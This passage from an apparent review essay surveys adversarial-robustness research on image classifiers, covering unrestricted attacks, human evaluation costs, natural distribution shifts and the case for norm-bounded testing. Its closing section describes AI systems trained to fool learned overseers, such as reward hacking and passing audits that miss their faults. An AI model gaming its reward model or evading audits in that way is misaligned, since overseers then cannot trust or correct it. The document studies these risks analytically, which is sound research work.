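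Gilmer and colleagues ran a more direct test on Mądry's group's MNIST model, which nobody had yet broken at its intended $l_\infty$ limit of 0.3. To mimic a harasser who must keep a victim recognisable, they required that an altered digit still be clearly the same digit. They let the attacker make any change to the background, defined as all pixels more than two steps from any bright pixel. The model's accuracy fell to 0%.

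In a second attack, they drew a line across the digit in a random direction and repeated this until the model made a mistake. The median number of tries was six. If every line had the same chance of success, about one in nine would have fooled the model. The attacker needed no access to the weights or training data, and no knowledge of machine learning.

Gilmer and colleagues called the 0% result unsurprising, since nobody had designed the model to resist such changes. The result is more informative about whether further progress on the norm-bounded problem would help. A larger $\varepsilon$ would not help, because the background changes were so large in every norm that any $\varepsilon$ large enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits.

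Training on a known kind of change often helps. Gilmer and colleagues mention networks that learned to read distorted text better than people can. But if a model has been trained to handle added lines, an attacker can add dots instead. Gilmer and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some kinds of change out of training and using them only to test whether robustness carries over to attacks the defender did not foresee.

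In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, which tests ImageNet models against attacks absent from their training, and created four new attacks for it. They found that existing defences gave little robustness to such attacks, and that $l_\infty$ tests alone revealed only a narrow range of a model's weaknesses.

A later benchmark, MultiRobustBench, tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint by a single researcher, reports that accuracy fell below random guessing when the attacker could pick the worst of these attacks for each model. A program that ignores the picture can't be fooled by changing it, so with ten equally common classes it would always score 10%, while a model that uses the picture can be pushed lower. The reported accuracy depends heavily on how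 strong the strongest attacks were. Average robustness across the attacks had improved over time, so defences helped against a mixture of attacks, though not against an attacker who could choose the worst one.

Recent attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet model had similarly uneven results. Fazlija and colleagues tried six methods of recolouring or regenerating photographs on a network trained to resist $l_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255, and the success rates ranged from 8% to 92%. The study had no undefended network to compare these rates with, so it can't show how much the training helped. It does show that a network that resists small changes can still fail almost completely when the colours of an image change.

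### The cost of human judgement

The best argument for keeping the norm limit is practical. If the limit is small enough, an altered picture keeps the original's label, so a program can score a defence on thousands of attacked pictures without anyone looking at them. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged this advantage, and knew of no function that could decide whether an arbitrary change preserves a picture's content.

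A program can also score attacks that aren't limited by a norm, as long as they come from a fixed list of changes that keep the label, such as drawing a line across a digit or rotating it by ten degrees. People are needed to judge the results only when the attacker may submit something outside any such list. Two projects have since shown what such an evaluation involves.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition in which about a hundred teams altered ImageNet photographs to fool networks they couldn't inspect. In the early stages, software multiplied three scores: the share of pictures that fooled the network, how natural the pictures looked as a group, and how close each was to its original. In the final stage, five people compared each successful picture with its original, voted on whether the meaning had changed,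 and graded the quality. With 5,000 pictures, the votes on meaning alone could reach 25,000 per team.

The software's second-stage scores matched the final ranking of the top five teams reasonably well. They agreed on first, third and fifth place but swapped second and fourth. The organisers said the runner-up rose from fourth because of the visual quality of its images.

Three of those five teams, including the winner, used ordinary $l_\infty$ perturbations. The winner tried budgets from 4 to 64 brightness levels and kept the smallest that fooled a set of substitute networks. The fourth-placed team tried many methods and chose $l_\infty$ changes because they earned a higher machine score. But the rules rewarded closeness to a given original, which a spammer has no reason to value, so these results are weak evidence that small perturbations are the best attack when any change is allowed.

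In the second project, Fazlija and colleagues studied whether people notice unrestricted attacks. They recruited participants online, tested them for colour blindness and attention, and asked each to rate 50 unaltered and 50 altered photographs. Of 599 people invited, 346 gave usable ratings. Three of the six attacks recolour a photograph, and the other three use diffusion models, a common type of image generator.

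| Attack | Method | Success against the network | Average rating, altered | Average rating, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | Recolours regions | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| SemAdv | Shifts all colours | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |

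The researchers allowed a difference of 0.2 points between altered and unaltered pictures, and every attack far exceeded it. The earlier papers that called these changes imperceptible were wrong, at least for attacks on a robust network. The attacks that fooled the network more often tended to be easier to notice, although six attacks are too few to establish a rule. The participants were unusually alert, since the instructions explained how people modify pictures and half of the pictures they saw were altered.

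These attacks therefore failed under Fazlija's definition. The ratings hardly matter under Brown's, which allows any degree of oddness as long as the picture's label is clear. The participants rated whether a picture looked modified but did not say what it showed, so the study does not establish how many of the pictures Brown's judges would have accepted.

A complete study of one attack costs about £215, or roughly 4 pence per rating. A research group can afford that, but the researchers also looked for cheaper substitutes. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, could rate every picture for about $5. It recognised at least 89% of the altered pictures from four of the attacks, but only 61% from ACA and 29% from AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to spot. Standard measures of image quality did worse, and together they ranked NCF, the most conspicuous attack, as the best.

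Human judges are therefore a reasonable way to test a defence without a norm limit, and the objection that no score is possible goes too far. They are much less practical for training a defence, because adversarial training needs newly attacked pictures at every step. Bartoldson and colleagues used 500 million training samples for their CIFAR-10 model. One human judgement per picture, at 4 pence each, would cost about £20 million, and people would have to give their answers while the training was running. A defender who wants to train against open-ended attacks therefore has to let an automatic rule decide which pictures keep their labels, and the attacker doesn't have to follow that rule.

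## Failures that occur without an attacker

Image classifiers also fail when nobody is trying to fool them. Fog, an unusual background or a new camera can be enough. A natural distribution shift is a difference of this kind between the pictures a model learned from and those it meets in use, with no attacker behind it. Such failures led to a criticism of small-perturbation research that doesn't depend on what attackers want:

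- Most harm from unreliable models comes from ordinary changes in the data.
- Robustness to small perturbations does not protect a model against those changes.
- Researchers who wanted reliable models therefore put much of their effort in the wrong place.

*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes errors on clean photographs as a practical problem, in contrast to "a more theoretical or abstract problem".

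There is some evidence that ordinary changes cause most failures. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for detecting diabetes from pictures of the retina, for which laboratory tests had revealed little about how it would perform in practice. In the phishing study described earlier, most of the pages that confused the detector were unlike its training data. But this evidence doesn't show which errors do the most harm, and harm is what the criticism is about. Someone who profits from an error can pick a damaging one and repeat it, so a small share of the errors could cause much of the damage.

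### Corrupted, re-collected and hard pictures

The simplest way to test for ordinary failures is to corrupt existing images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and fog, to ImageNet test images at five strengths. The corruptions don't depend on the model being tested, so the benchmark measures average performance and can miss rare failures that a worst-case search would find.

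The drop is still large. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that a standard network, ResNet-50, labelled 76.2% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly but averaged only 50.9% across 12 of the corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that years of progress in ordinary accuracy had barely changed how robust networks were relative to that accuracy. They also found that a defence against adversarial examples made networks substantially more robust to common perturbations, although attackers already knew how to get around it.

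Corrupted pictures are still artificial. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) instead collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same website and roughly the same years, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. A model that had learned to recognise the objects should have scored about the same on both sets, but every model scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new one. The best fell from 83% to 72%. On a similar remake of CIFAR-10, models lost 3 to 15 points.

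Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, since models nearly recovered their old scores when the team kept only the easiest candidates. The results did not fit the explanation that researchers had gradually tuned their models to the old test pictures. The newest models should then have lost the most accuracy, but they generally lost less than older ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed. People do about equally well on both sets. A difference in selection that the team had tried hard to avoid therefore lowered the models' accuracy by about as much as five years of research had raised it.

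Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, a dataset of photographs that models get wrong, and introduced it in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), they ran a ResNet-50 on photographs that users had uploaded and tagged. They deleted every picture that the network labelled correctly or got wrong with low confidence, then removed pictures containing several objects by hand. This left 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 categories. The word "adversarial" refers only to the search, which amounts to carrying out the test set attack in advance.

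The selection guarantees a very low score for ResNet-50, but networks that had no part in choosing the photographs also do badly on them. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) reported in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* that EfficientNet-B4, a newer and much more accurate network, got only 26.4% right. Later networks improved quickly. Taori and colleagues found that, among networks better than ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. On Recht's new photographs, each extra point came with about 1.1. Choosing pictures that one network gets wrong seems to produce a test that is hardest for networks of about the same accuracy.

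### Effective robustness

A more accurate model usually does better on all of these tests, so a higher score doesn't show that a training method made the model more robust. Taori and colleagues tried to separate gains in robustness from gains in accuracy by comparing 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, using about a billion predictions. They describe 78 models with standard training, 86 with some method meant to increase robustness and 30 trained on much more data, although these counts total only 194.

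For each natural shift, they plotted the standard models' accuracy on the original test set, $\mathrm{acc}_1$, against their accuracy on the shifted one, $\mathrm{acc}_2$. The points lay close to a line for most of the shifts. This line, $\beta$, gives the shifted accuracy one would expect from a standard model with a given original accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is how far it scores above the line:

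$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Recht and colleagues' ImageNet results give a simple version of the line, $\beta(x) = 1.11x - 20.2$, with accuracies in per cent. Suppose model A scores 80% on the old pictures and 75% on the new ones, while model B scores 90% and 76%. The line predicts 68.6% for A and 79.7% for B on the new pictures. A's effective robustness is therefore +6.4 points and B's is −3.7, even though B gets more of the new pictures right. Taori and colleagues fitted lines after converting each accuracy $x$, expressed as a fraction, to $\log(x/(1-x))$. This conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and it gave a better fit.

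A method can score well on this measure even if it lowers both accuracies, because the model may still end up above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in a model's accuracy on the shifted set when the method is applied. A useful method should have a positive score on both measures.

### What adversarial training gained on natural shifts

Adversarial training barely improved effective robustness on Recht's new photographs, with the adversarially trained models ranging from about −0.5 to +1.4 points. The model at the top of that range, a ResNet-50 trained with an $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255, labelled only 47.9% of the original ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so it did far worse on the new pictures as well. Across the non-standard models, the correlation between robustness to small attacks and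 effective robustness on the new photographs was only −0.05.

The results for video were different. People see almost no difference between neighbouring video frames, but a classifier may label one correctly and the next wrongly. In two of the tests, a model is correct only if it labels every one of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames correctly. The table shows the average results for adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50.

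| Video test | Effective robustness (points) | Relative robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +4.3 | −8.5 |
| YTBB-Robust | +3.9 | −0.7 |

Adversarial training made the networks steadier from frame to frame than their accuracy would predict. But it also made them less accurate overall, so the ordinary network still did better on the video tests on average. The correlation with robustness to small attacks was strong here, at 0.84 on the first test and 0.70 on the second. This makes sense because the tests require the same label on similar-looking frames, which is the closest natural counterpart to the norm-bounded setting.

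One adversarially trained network showed a clear net gain on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet objects. It scored 22.7 points above the line and 5.7 points above the same network without the training. It also had layers for removing noise, so the training may not account for the whole gain. Taori and colleagues left the cause open. Earlier work cited by Xie and colleagues suggests that adversarially trained networks rely less on texture and more on shape. This could be one reason for the gain, since a sculpture of a dog has a dog's shape but not its fur.

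Robustness to small perturbations helps with some natural shifts but not with ordinary new photographs, and the accompanying loss of accuracy often outweighs the benefit.

### From errors in noise to the nearest error

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argued that small adversarial perturbations and errors on randomly corrupted pictures come from the same weakness. It starts with a linear classifier, whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Let $d$ be the $l_2$ distance from a clean picture to that boundary, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value.

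Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is a single normal random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the picture has. The classifier makes a mistake when the number exceeds $d$, which happens with probability $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal number falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

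$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Suppose the classifier gets 1% of noisy pictures wrong at $\sigma = 0.1$, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 colour values. A 1% error rate under this noise therefore implies an error about 24 times closer than a typical noisy picture. For the nearest error to be 0.5 away, the classifier could get only about one in 3.5 million noisy pictures wrong.

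Neural networks are not linear, so the group measured both quantities on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy versions wrong, and used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. For most pictures, the results were close to the formula's prediction. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted such an error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found a different error much closer, at 0.024.

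Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that holds for any classifier. If the error rate $\mu$ in noise is below one half, at least half of the *noisy* pictures lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The theorem does not cover the clean picture at the centre of the noise, so a network could be robust there and still handle noise badly. Mądry's MNIST network is an example, since adversarial training made it robust to small changes without making it better at classifying noisy digits.

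Because of this connection, researchers can easily check a new defence by measuring whether it improves accuracy in noise. Ford's group tested several published ImageNet defences that had seemed to work only because they blocked gradient attacks, and none of them did. Like the search over rotations and shifts, this check uses no gradients. Failing it is a reason to suspect a defence but doesn't prove that the defence is ineffective, since the MNIST network failed and still resisted small perturbations.

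Small changes that nobody searched for can also greatly reduce a network's accuracy. One of the group's networks correctly labelled 57% of very noisy ImageNet pictures when the software added the noise directly, but only 10% of the published copies of those pictures. The copies differed only in their JPEG compression, which people can hardly see.

### Better with blur, worse in fog

If noise and small perturbations expose the same weakness, adversarial training should help with other corruptions too. Yin and colleagues found that it improves accuracy on some corruptions and reduces it on others. The table shows the accuracy of two CIFAR-10 networks on each corruption, averaged over five strengths.

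| Pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% |
| Changed contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Changed brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% |

Whether this counts as progress depends on how one averages. Accuracy rose by almost four points, but the usual summary score got worse. That score, the mean corruption error, divides the network's error on each corruption by a baseline network's error and averages the ratios:

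$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_s E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_s E_{k,s}(f_0)}.$$

Here $E_{k,s}$ is the error rate on corruption $k$ at strength $s$, $f$ is the network under test and $f_0$ is the baseline, in this case the ordinary network. With adversarial training, glass blur error fell from 43.2% to 19.8%, a ratio of 0.46, while fog error rose from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of 2.73. The blur gain is larger in percentage points, but the fog loss changes the ratio more because the ordinary network rarely made mistakes in fog. Overall, the adversarially trained network scored 108%, worse than the baseline's 100%.

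Yin and colleagues explained the pattern by splitting pictures into fine detail (high frequencies) and gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies). Noise and blur mostly affect fine detail, while fog and contrast mostly affect the gradual changes. Ordinary networks rely on detail that people barely notice. A network trained and tested on ImageNet pictures containing only such detail still got over 50% right. Adversarial training seems to make a network rely less on fine detail and more on gradual changes, so it does worse when a corruption affects the gradual changes.

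The group tested this by adding noise of a fixed $l_2$ size at chosen frequencies. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one when the noise was only in the lowest frequencies, but it did much worse when the noise was high-frequency. By this explanation, training a network on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog should have prepared it for fog, but accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

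Yin's group also tested networks on changes kept out of training, as Gilmer and colleagues had suggested. For each of 13 corruptions, they trained a network on all the others available and tested it on the missing one. It was more accurate than the ordinary network in 12 of the 13 cases, and accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54% to 90%. But the training set still included other kinds of noise, so impulse noise was not very different from what the network had trained on. Fog resembles fewer of the other corruptions, and accuracy on it rose by less than one percentage point. Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on one or a few corruptions and found that the benefit was mostly limited to those corruptions.

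AutoAugment, a more varied mixture of image transformations that its designers had tuned for ordinary accuracy, did better. Yin's group removed its brightness and contrast changes so that corruptions of those kinds would remain a fair test. The network averaged 86% accuracy on corrupted images, with a mean corruption error of 64%, and got worse on only one corruption, pixelation. On CIFAR-10, this method made a network more robust to ordinary corruption than adversarial training did, even though it used no attacks.

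### Adversarial examples as extra training data

Adversarial examples can still be useful for training a network that nobody expects to be attacked. Xie and colleagues first measured the drop in accuracy on clean images that such training usually causes. For EfficientNet-B3 on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.2%. They suspected that adversarial and clean images interfere with each other in the batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values using their average and spread over the current batch of images. Adversarial images produce a different average and spread, so values calculated from a mixed batch don't fit either kind well.

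The AdvProp method trains a network on both clean and attacked pictures, with separate normalisation layers for the attacked ones. The network shares all its other weights between the two and drops the extra layers after training. The attacks used $l_\infty$ budgets of 1/255 to 4/255. EfficientNet-B7, the largest network tested with and without AdvProp, did better with it on every test.

| Test | Ordinary training | AdvProp |
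|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-A accuracy | 37.7% | 44.7% |
| Accuracy on pictures with altered textures | 21.8% | 26.6% |
| ImageNet-C mean corruption error (lower is better) | 59.4% | 52.9% |

The gains were smaller in smaller networks, and EfficientNet-B3 gained only 0.1 points on ImageNet-A. If each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A, as Taori's results suggest, the 0.7-point rise in ordinary accuracy would by itself predict at least 5.6 points of the seven-point gain on ImageNet-A. On Recht's new photographs, AdvProp raised the same network's effective robustness by only about 0.3 points. Xie and colleagues showed that small perturbations can make a network more accurate, but much of the improvement on natural pictures may have come from that accuracy.

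### Models trained on far more pictures

In Taori's tests, training on much larger and more varied image datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, but it did little for robustness to small perturbations. The table's last column shows average accuracy under four attacks with very small budgets, at most 2/255 in $l_\infty$ and 0.5 in $l_2$.

| Network and training | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on the new photographs (points) | Accuracy under small attacks |
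|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | −0.77 | 21% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial (4/255) | 62.4% | +0.53 | 60% |
| EfficientNet-B5, AutoAugment | 83.6% | +0.25 | 32% |
| EfficientNet-B5, AutoAugment and AdvProp | 84.3% | +0.51 | 50% |
| ResNeXt-101, a billion Instagram pictures | 85.4% | +1.26 | 24% |

The network trained on a billion Instagram pictures was the most accurate of the five and had the highest effective robustness, but tiny perturbations fooled it almost as often as they fooled the ordinary ResNet-50. More data didn't guarantee natural robustness either, since another network, trained on 300 million pictures, had slightly negative effective robustness.

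Later models learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, was an early example, and it lost much less accuracy than ImageNet-trained networks on several of these test sets. Such results are harder to interpret because a very broad training set may already contain plenty of sketches and odd photographs, in which case the test no longer measures a shift. Taori and colleagues had the same difficulty with the Instagram pictures, since they could not find out how many showed paintings or sculptures.

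Small perturbations still worked against systems built on large image-and-text models in 2025, as in the web-agent experiments described earlier. Outsiders have trouble measuring either kind of robustness in the leading commercial models of 2025 and 2026, because developers usually keep the weights and training data secret.

### Whether the effort was misplaced

Even if ordinary changes cause most of the harm, researchers wasted their effort only if they could have achieved more by working on something else. Taori's results give limited support for that. Most other robustness methods, including changes to network design and training on corrupted pictures, also failed to help consistently with natural shifts. Larger training sets did help, but the best of these networks only narrowed the loss on Recht's photographs from 8.6 to 7.5 points. In 2020, small-perturbation researchers had no ready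 alternative to adopt.

The criticism also does not apply to papers whose aim was security. Taori and colleagues wrote that they did not want their results to become a reason to stop research on adversarial examples, which they called "a genuine security problem". A defence against a real attacker would be worth having even if it did not help a model in fog, but this argument is only as strong as the case that such an attacker exists.

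The criticism is strongest against papers that presented robustness to small perturbations as evidence that a model would be reliable in general. Ford and colleagues recommended that every paper on a defence also report accuracy on corrupted images. This test would have taken little extra work and would have revealed the drop in accuracy on images with added fog or altered contrast.

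## The case for norm-bounded robustness as a test of worst-case reliability

In 2018 and 2019, several leading researchers defended the norm-bounded setting as a simplified version of the harder problem of making a model reliable on the worst inputs it could receive. They did not claim that the setting described real attackers or ordinary changes in the data.

### A simple problem for basic research

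Goodfellow gave this defence in a June 2018 lecture, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a month before he and Gilmer's group published their criticism. He called the setting a "toy game" and compared it to the fruit fly, which biologists study because it is convenient. He wrote that such games are "primarily tools for basic research, and not models of real-world security scenarios".

Goodfellow wanted to know how a classifier performs on every possible picture, and a norm limit lets researchers give an unlabelled picture the label of a close neighbour. On this account, the budget $\varepsilon$ is the distance over which a label can safely be reused, and it does not describe attackers. Goodfellow advised making $\varepsilon$ as large as possible without changing the correct label, and called it a common misconception that the changes should be imperceptible.

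This answers the complaint that attackers don't have to respect $\varepsilon$. But a researcher who follows the advice works with perturbations almost large enough to change an image's correct label, and the usual MNIST limit of 0.3 already allows such changes for some digits.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the idea in terms of risk. They had in mind systems for which even one catastrophic failure is unacceptable. For such a system, the important quantity is the largest loss on any input that could occur. Computing it would mean searching every such input and knowing the right answer to each. The group used the average of many local worst cases as a substitute, which lies between two other quantities:

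$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]}_{\text{average}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in N_\varepsilon(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big]}_{\text{average local worst case}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\max_{(x,y)} L(\theta,x,y)}_{\text{overall worst case}}.$$

Here $N_\varepsilon(x)$ contains the pictures within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ that could occur in use, and all of them must have the same correct label as $x$. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the three quantities for Mądry's CIFAR-10 network are 12.7%, at least 54.2%, and 100%. The overall worst case is 100% for any model that makes a single mistake, so unlike the middle quantity, it can't be used to compare imperfect models.

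Uesato and colleagues called the local problem a "necessary subproblem", because a model with a small overall worst-case loss must also have small local worst-case losses. Their inequality covers only pictures that could occur, while the usual attacks search every pixel pattern within the norm bound. Many of those patterns may never appear in a camera image. A model that failed only on them would get a poor robustness score even if it never made a mistake in use.

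Olsson, who had announced the bird-or-bicycle contest with Brown, separated the two ways of reading the research in a post called *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019). She wrote that experts usually understood the distinction but that journalists and policymakers often missed it. She thought adversarial examples were well worth studying, but she found most of the usual justifications "overly literal" and preferred to call the examples a proof of concept. If a system is safe only as long as its classifier never makes an obvious mistake, the ease of finding small perturbations that cause one shows that the system is unsafe.

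One reliable demonstration is enough to establish this, and Szegedy and colleagues provided one in 2013. Olsson's argument is therefore a good reason to take the problem seriously, but doesn't by itself explain why researchers needed thousands more papers on the same setting.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gave three common reasons to study defences: to stop real attackers, to measure worst-case behaviour, and to track progress towards human abilities. Its nine writers, including Goodfellow, Mądry and Papernot, called the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited". In a footnote to the familiar road-sign example, for which they cited Papernot's earlier work, they conceded that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

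Proponents of norm-bounded robustness valued it because it specifies exactly what the attacker may do. Without such limits, a claim that a model is "robust" can't be tested, since an attacker could replace the whole picture. Once the limits are stated, a single stronger attack within them can prove the claim wrong. Proponents also asked researchers to match their tests to their motive. A spam filter whose attackers can't download it needs a different evaluation from a car's vision system that must not fail in the worst case.

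The comparison with people also doesn't depend on there being an attacker. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues called the gap in robustness between models and people "astonishingly large", although people given very little time also seemed vulnerable to some adversarial examples. By 2024 the gap on CIFAR-10 had narrowed to about 74% for models against 90% for people, if Bartoldson's rough estimate for people is right.

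### Failures too rare for random testing

To illustrate the worst-case motive, Carlini and colleagues imagined a system that fails once in a billion inputs. If the tests are independent, the chance that a million of them include at least one failure is

$$1-\big(1-10^{-9}\big)^{10^6} \approx 1-e^{-0.001} \approx 0.09995\%.$$

Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion, and testers try a million inputs chosen at random. They would have a more than 99.9% chance of seeing no failures. A million tests without a failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about three in a million, which is 3,000 times the true rate. The testers would need about three billion tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the system handled a billion inputs a day, it would fail about once a day on average.

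A directed search can do much better than random testing because each gradient indicates where to look next, but a random test that the model passes gives almost no guidance. Gilmer's experiment with an artificial dataset showed that a search can reliably find very rare errors.

A gradient-based search can miss failures. If a model fails only when a few pixels have one exact combination of values, and its loss is flat everywhere else, the gradient doesn't point toward the failure, and the search is no better than guessing.

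### What an unsuccessful attack rules out

Carlini later made a stronger claim in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend. He argued that if an adversary can't make a system fail, chance won't either, because the adversary could have chosen anything that chance might produce.

This inference requires coverage, meaning that the search is allowed to try every input that could occur by chance, and completeness, meaning that the search will find a failure if any input within its limits causes one.

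The norm-bounded setting covers very few of the ways an image can change. It includes rounding errors, faint sensor noise and very light compression, and a model that passed a complete test could be trusted to handle these on the pictures tested. It excludes fog, most rotations and nearly all new photographs. The choice of norm matters even for small changes, because a model that scores well under one norm can fail under another. Talluri therefore tested ten models from a public leaderboard with $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ budgets.

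Even with a larger budget, robust accuracy measures the worst case only around each test picture, and the test pictures are a random sample. Suppose that one picture in a million has an error nearby. A test set of 10,000 pictures has only about a 1% chance of containing such a picture, so the test would probably still miss these rare failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that even a guarantee at a fixed set of points is not a guarantee for the model as a whole.

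Gradient attacks aren't complete, since they can stop at a change that is bad but not the worst. If millions of people use the system, random variation may also produce many more changes than the attacker tried. A mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the label does provide completeness, but it doesn't improve coverage and isn't always possible. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, cites a defence called DensePure that could certify 77.8% of ImageNet pictures at a small $l_2$ budget and 54.6% at three times that budget.

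The inference also works in only one direction, because a successful attack doesn't show that chance would cause the same failure. In the linear example at the start, the attacker's change flips the label, but a change of the same size with random directions would do so less than once in $10^{179}$ tries. Ford and colleagues did find that the nearby error roughly predicts how often a network fails in much heavier noise. But attacks have succeeded on at least some pictures for every published model, so researchers have never been able to apply Carlini's inference to a whole test set.

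### Necessary for which goal

Defenders of the setting often say that robustness to small perturbations is necessary for real robustness but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic threat models.

The logic is sound if the realistic attacker can do everything that the norm-bounded attacker can, because extra options can't make an attacker weaker. An advertising network meets this condition if it can download an ad blocker and edit each pixel of an advertisement. Someone who can only put stickers on a sign lacks these abilities, since the camera may not capture a faint pattern. The condition also fails when the attacker can't obtain the model, which was true for most of the systems in Grosse's survey.

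Even where small-perturbation robustness is necessary for security, improving it may bring no benefit. If a visible patch fools a model every time, an attacker can still succeed with the patch after the success rate of small perturbations falls from 90% to 30%. The improvement matters only once a defense also blocks the patch.

When there is no attacker, a model doesn't need to be robust to every small perturbation to be reliable. The network trained on Instagram pictures performed well on new photographs but was still easy to fool with small changes. A model could in principle work perfectly for years and still fail on patterns nobody ever shows it.

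Norm-bounded robustness is most convincing as a test of worst-case reliability when the goal is for a classifier to see as people do. If people would give every image within the perturbation budget the same label, a classifier that changes its answer has failed at that goal, whether or not the image could occur in practice. This argument holds only if the original labels stay correct. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget, about 7% of attacked images become invalid, meaning that their original labels no longer fit. A high score is still evidence of good perception, but a perfect score is evidence against it, because the model must be keeping some wrong labels.

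### Training against a learned overseer

One version of the worst-case argument involves an adversary but no human attacker. Developers often train one AI system on another's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a language model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

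*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, argues that this training amounts to an attack on the reward model, because it searches for outputs that score highly, including outputs that people would dislike. An output with an undeserved high score is then a kind of adversarial example that an ordinary training algorithm has found.

For this to be dangerous, several things have to be true:

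- Learned overseers remain easy to fool, even as AI systems become more capable.
- The training rewards the main system for outputs that fool the overseer.
- The search finds such outputs faster than people can notice them and correct the overseer.
- The resulting behaviour is harmful, and not just useless.

There was good evidence for the second condition in 2023. Reward models for language gave high scores to gibberish, so developers had to penalise language models for moving too far from their original behaviour. In another experiment, a system trained on human judgements learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't. For the first condition, FAR.AI pointed to a decade of failed defences and to its own attack on a Go program that plays better than any person. These examples provide less evidence for the last condition, since gibberish is easy to spot and does little damage.

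FAR.AI subjectively rated the risk of several ways of using one learned model, the "helper", to train or check another.

| How developers use the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| To score the main system during training | Medium | High | High |
| To help people supervise work they can't fully check | Medium | High | High |
| As a model of human behaviour to copy | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
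| As a copy of a human-like model that can consult further copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| To audit the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The last row shows that the pressure can be indirect. An audit gives the main system no training signal, but developers are unlikely to throw away an expensive model after one failed audit. They will probably adjust the training and try again, and after enough rounds they may select a model that passes because the audit does not detect its faults.

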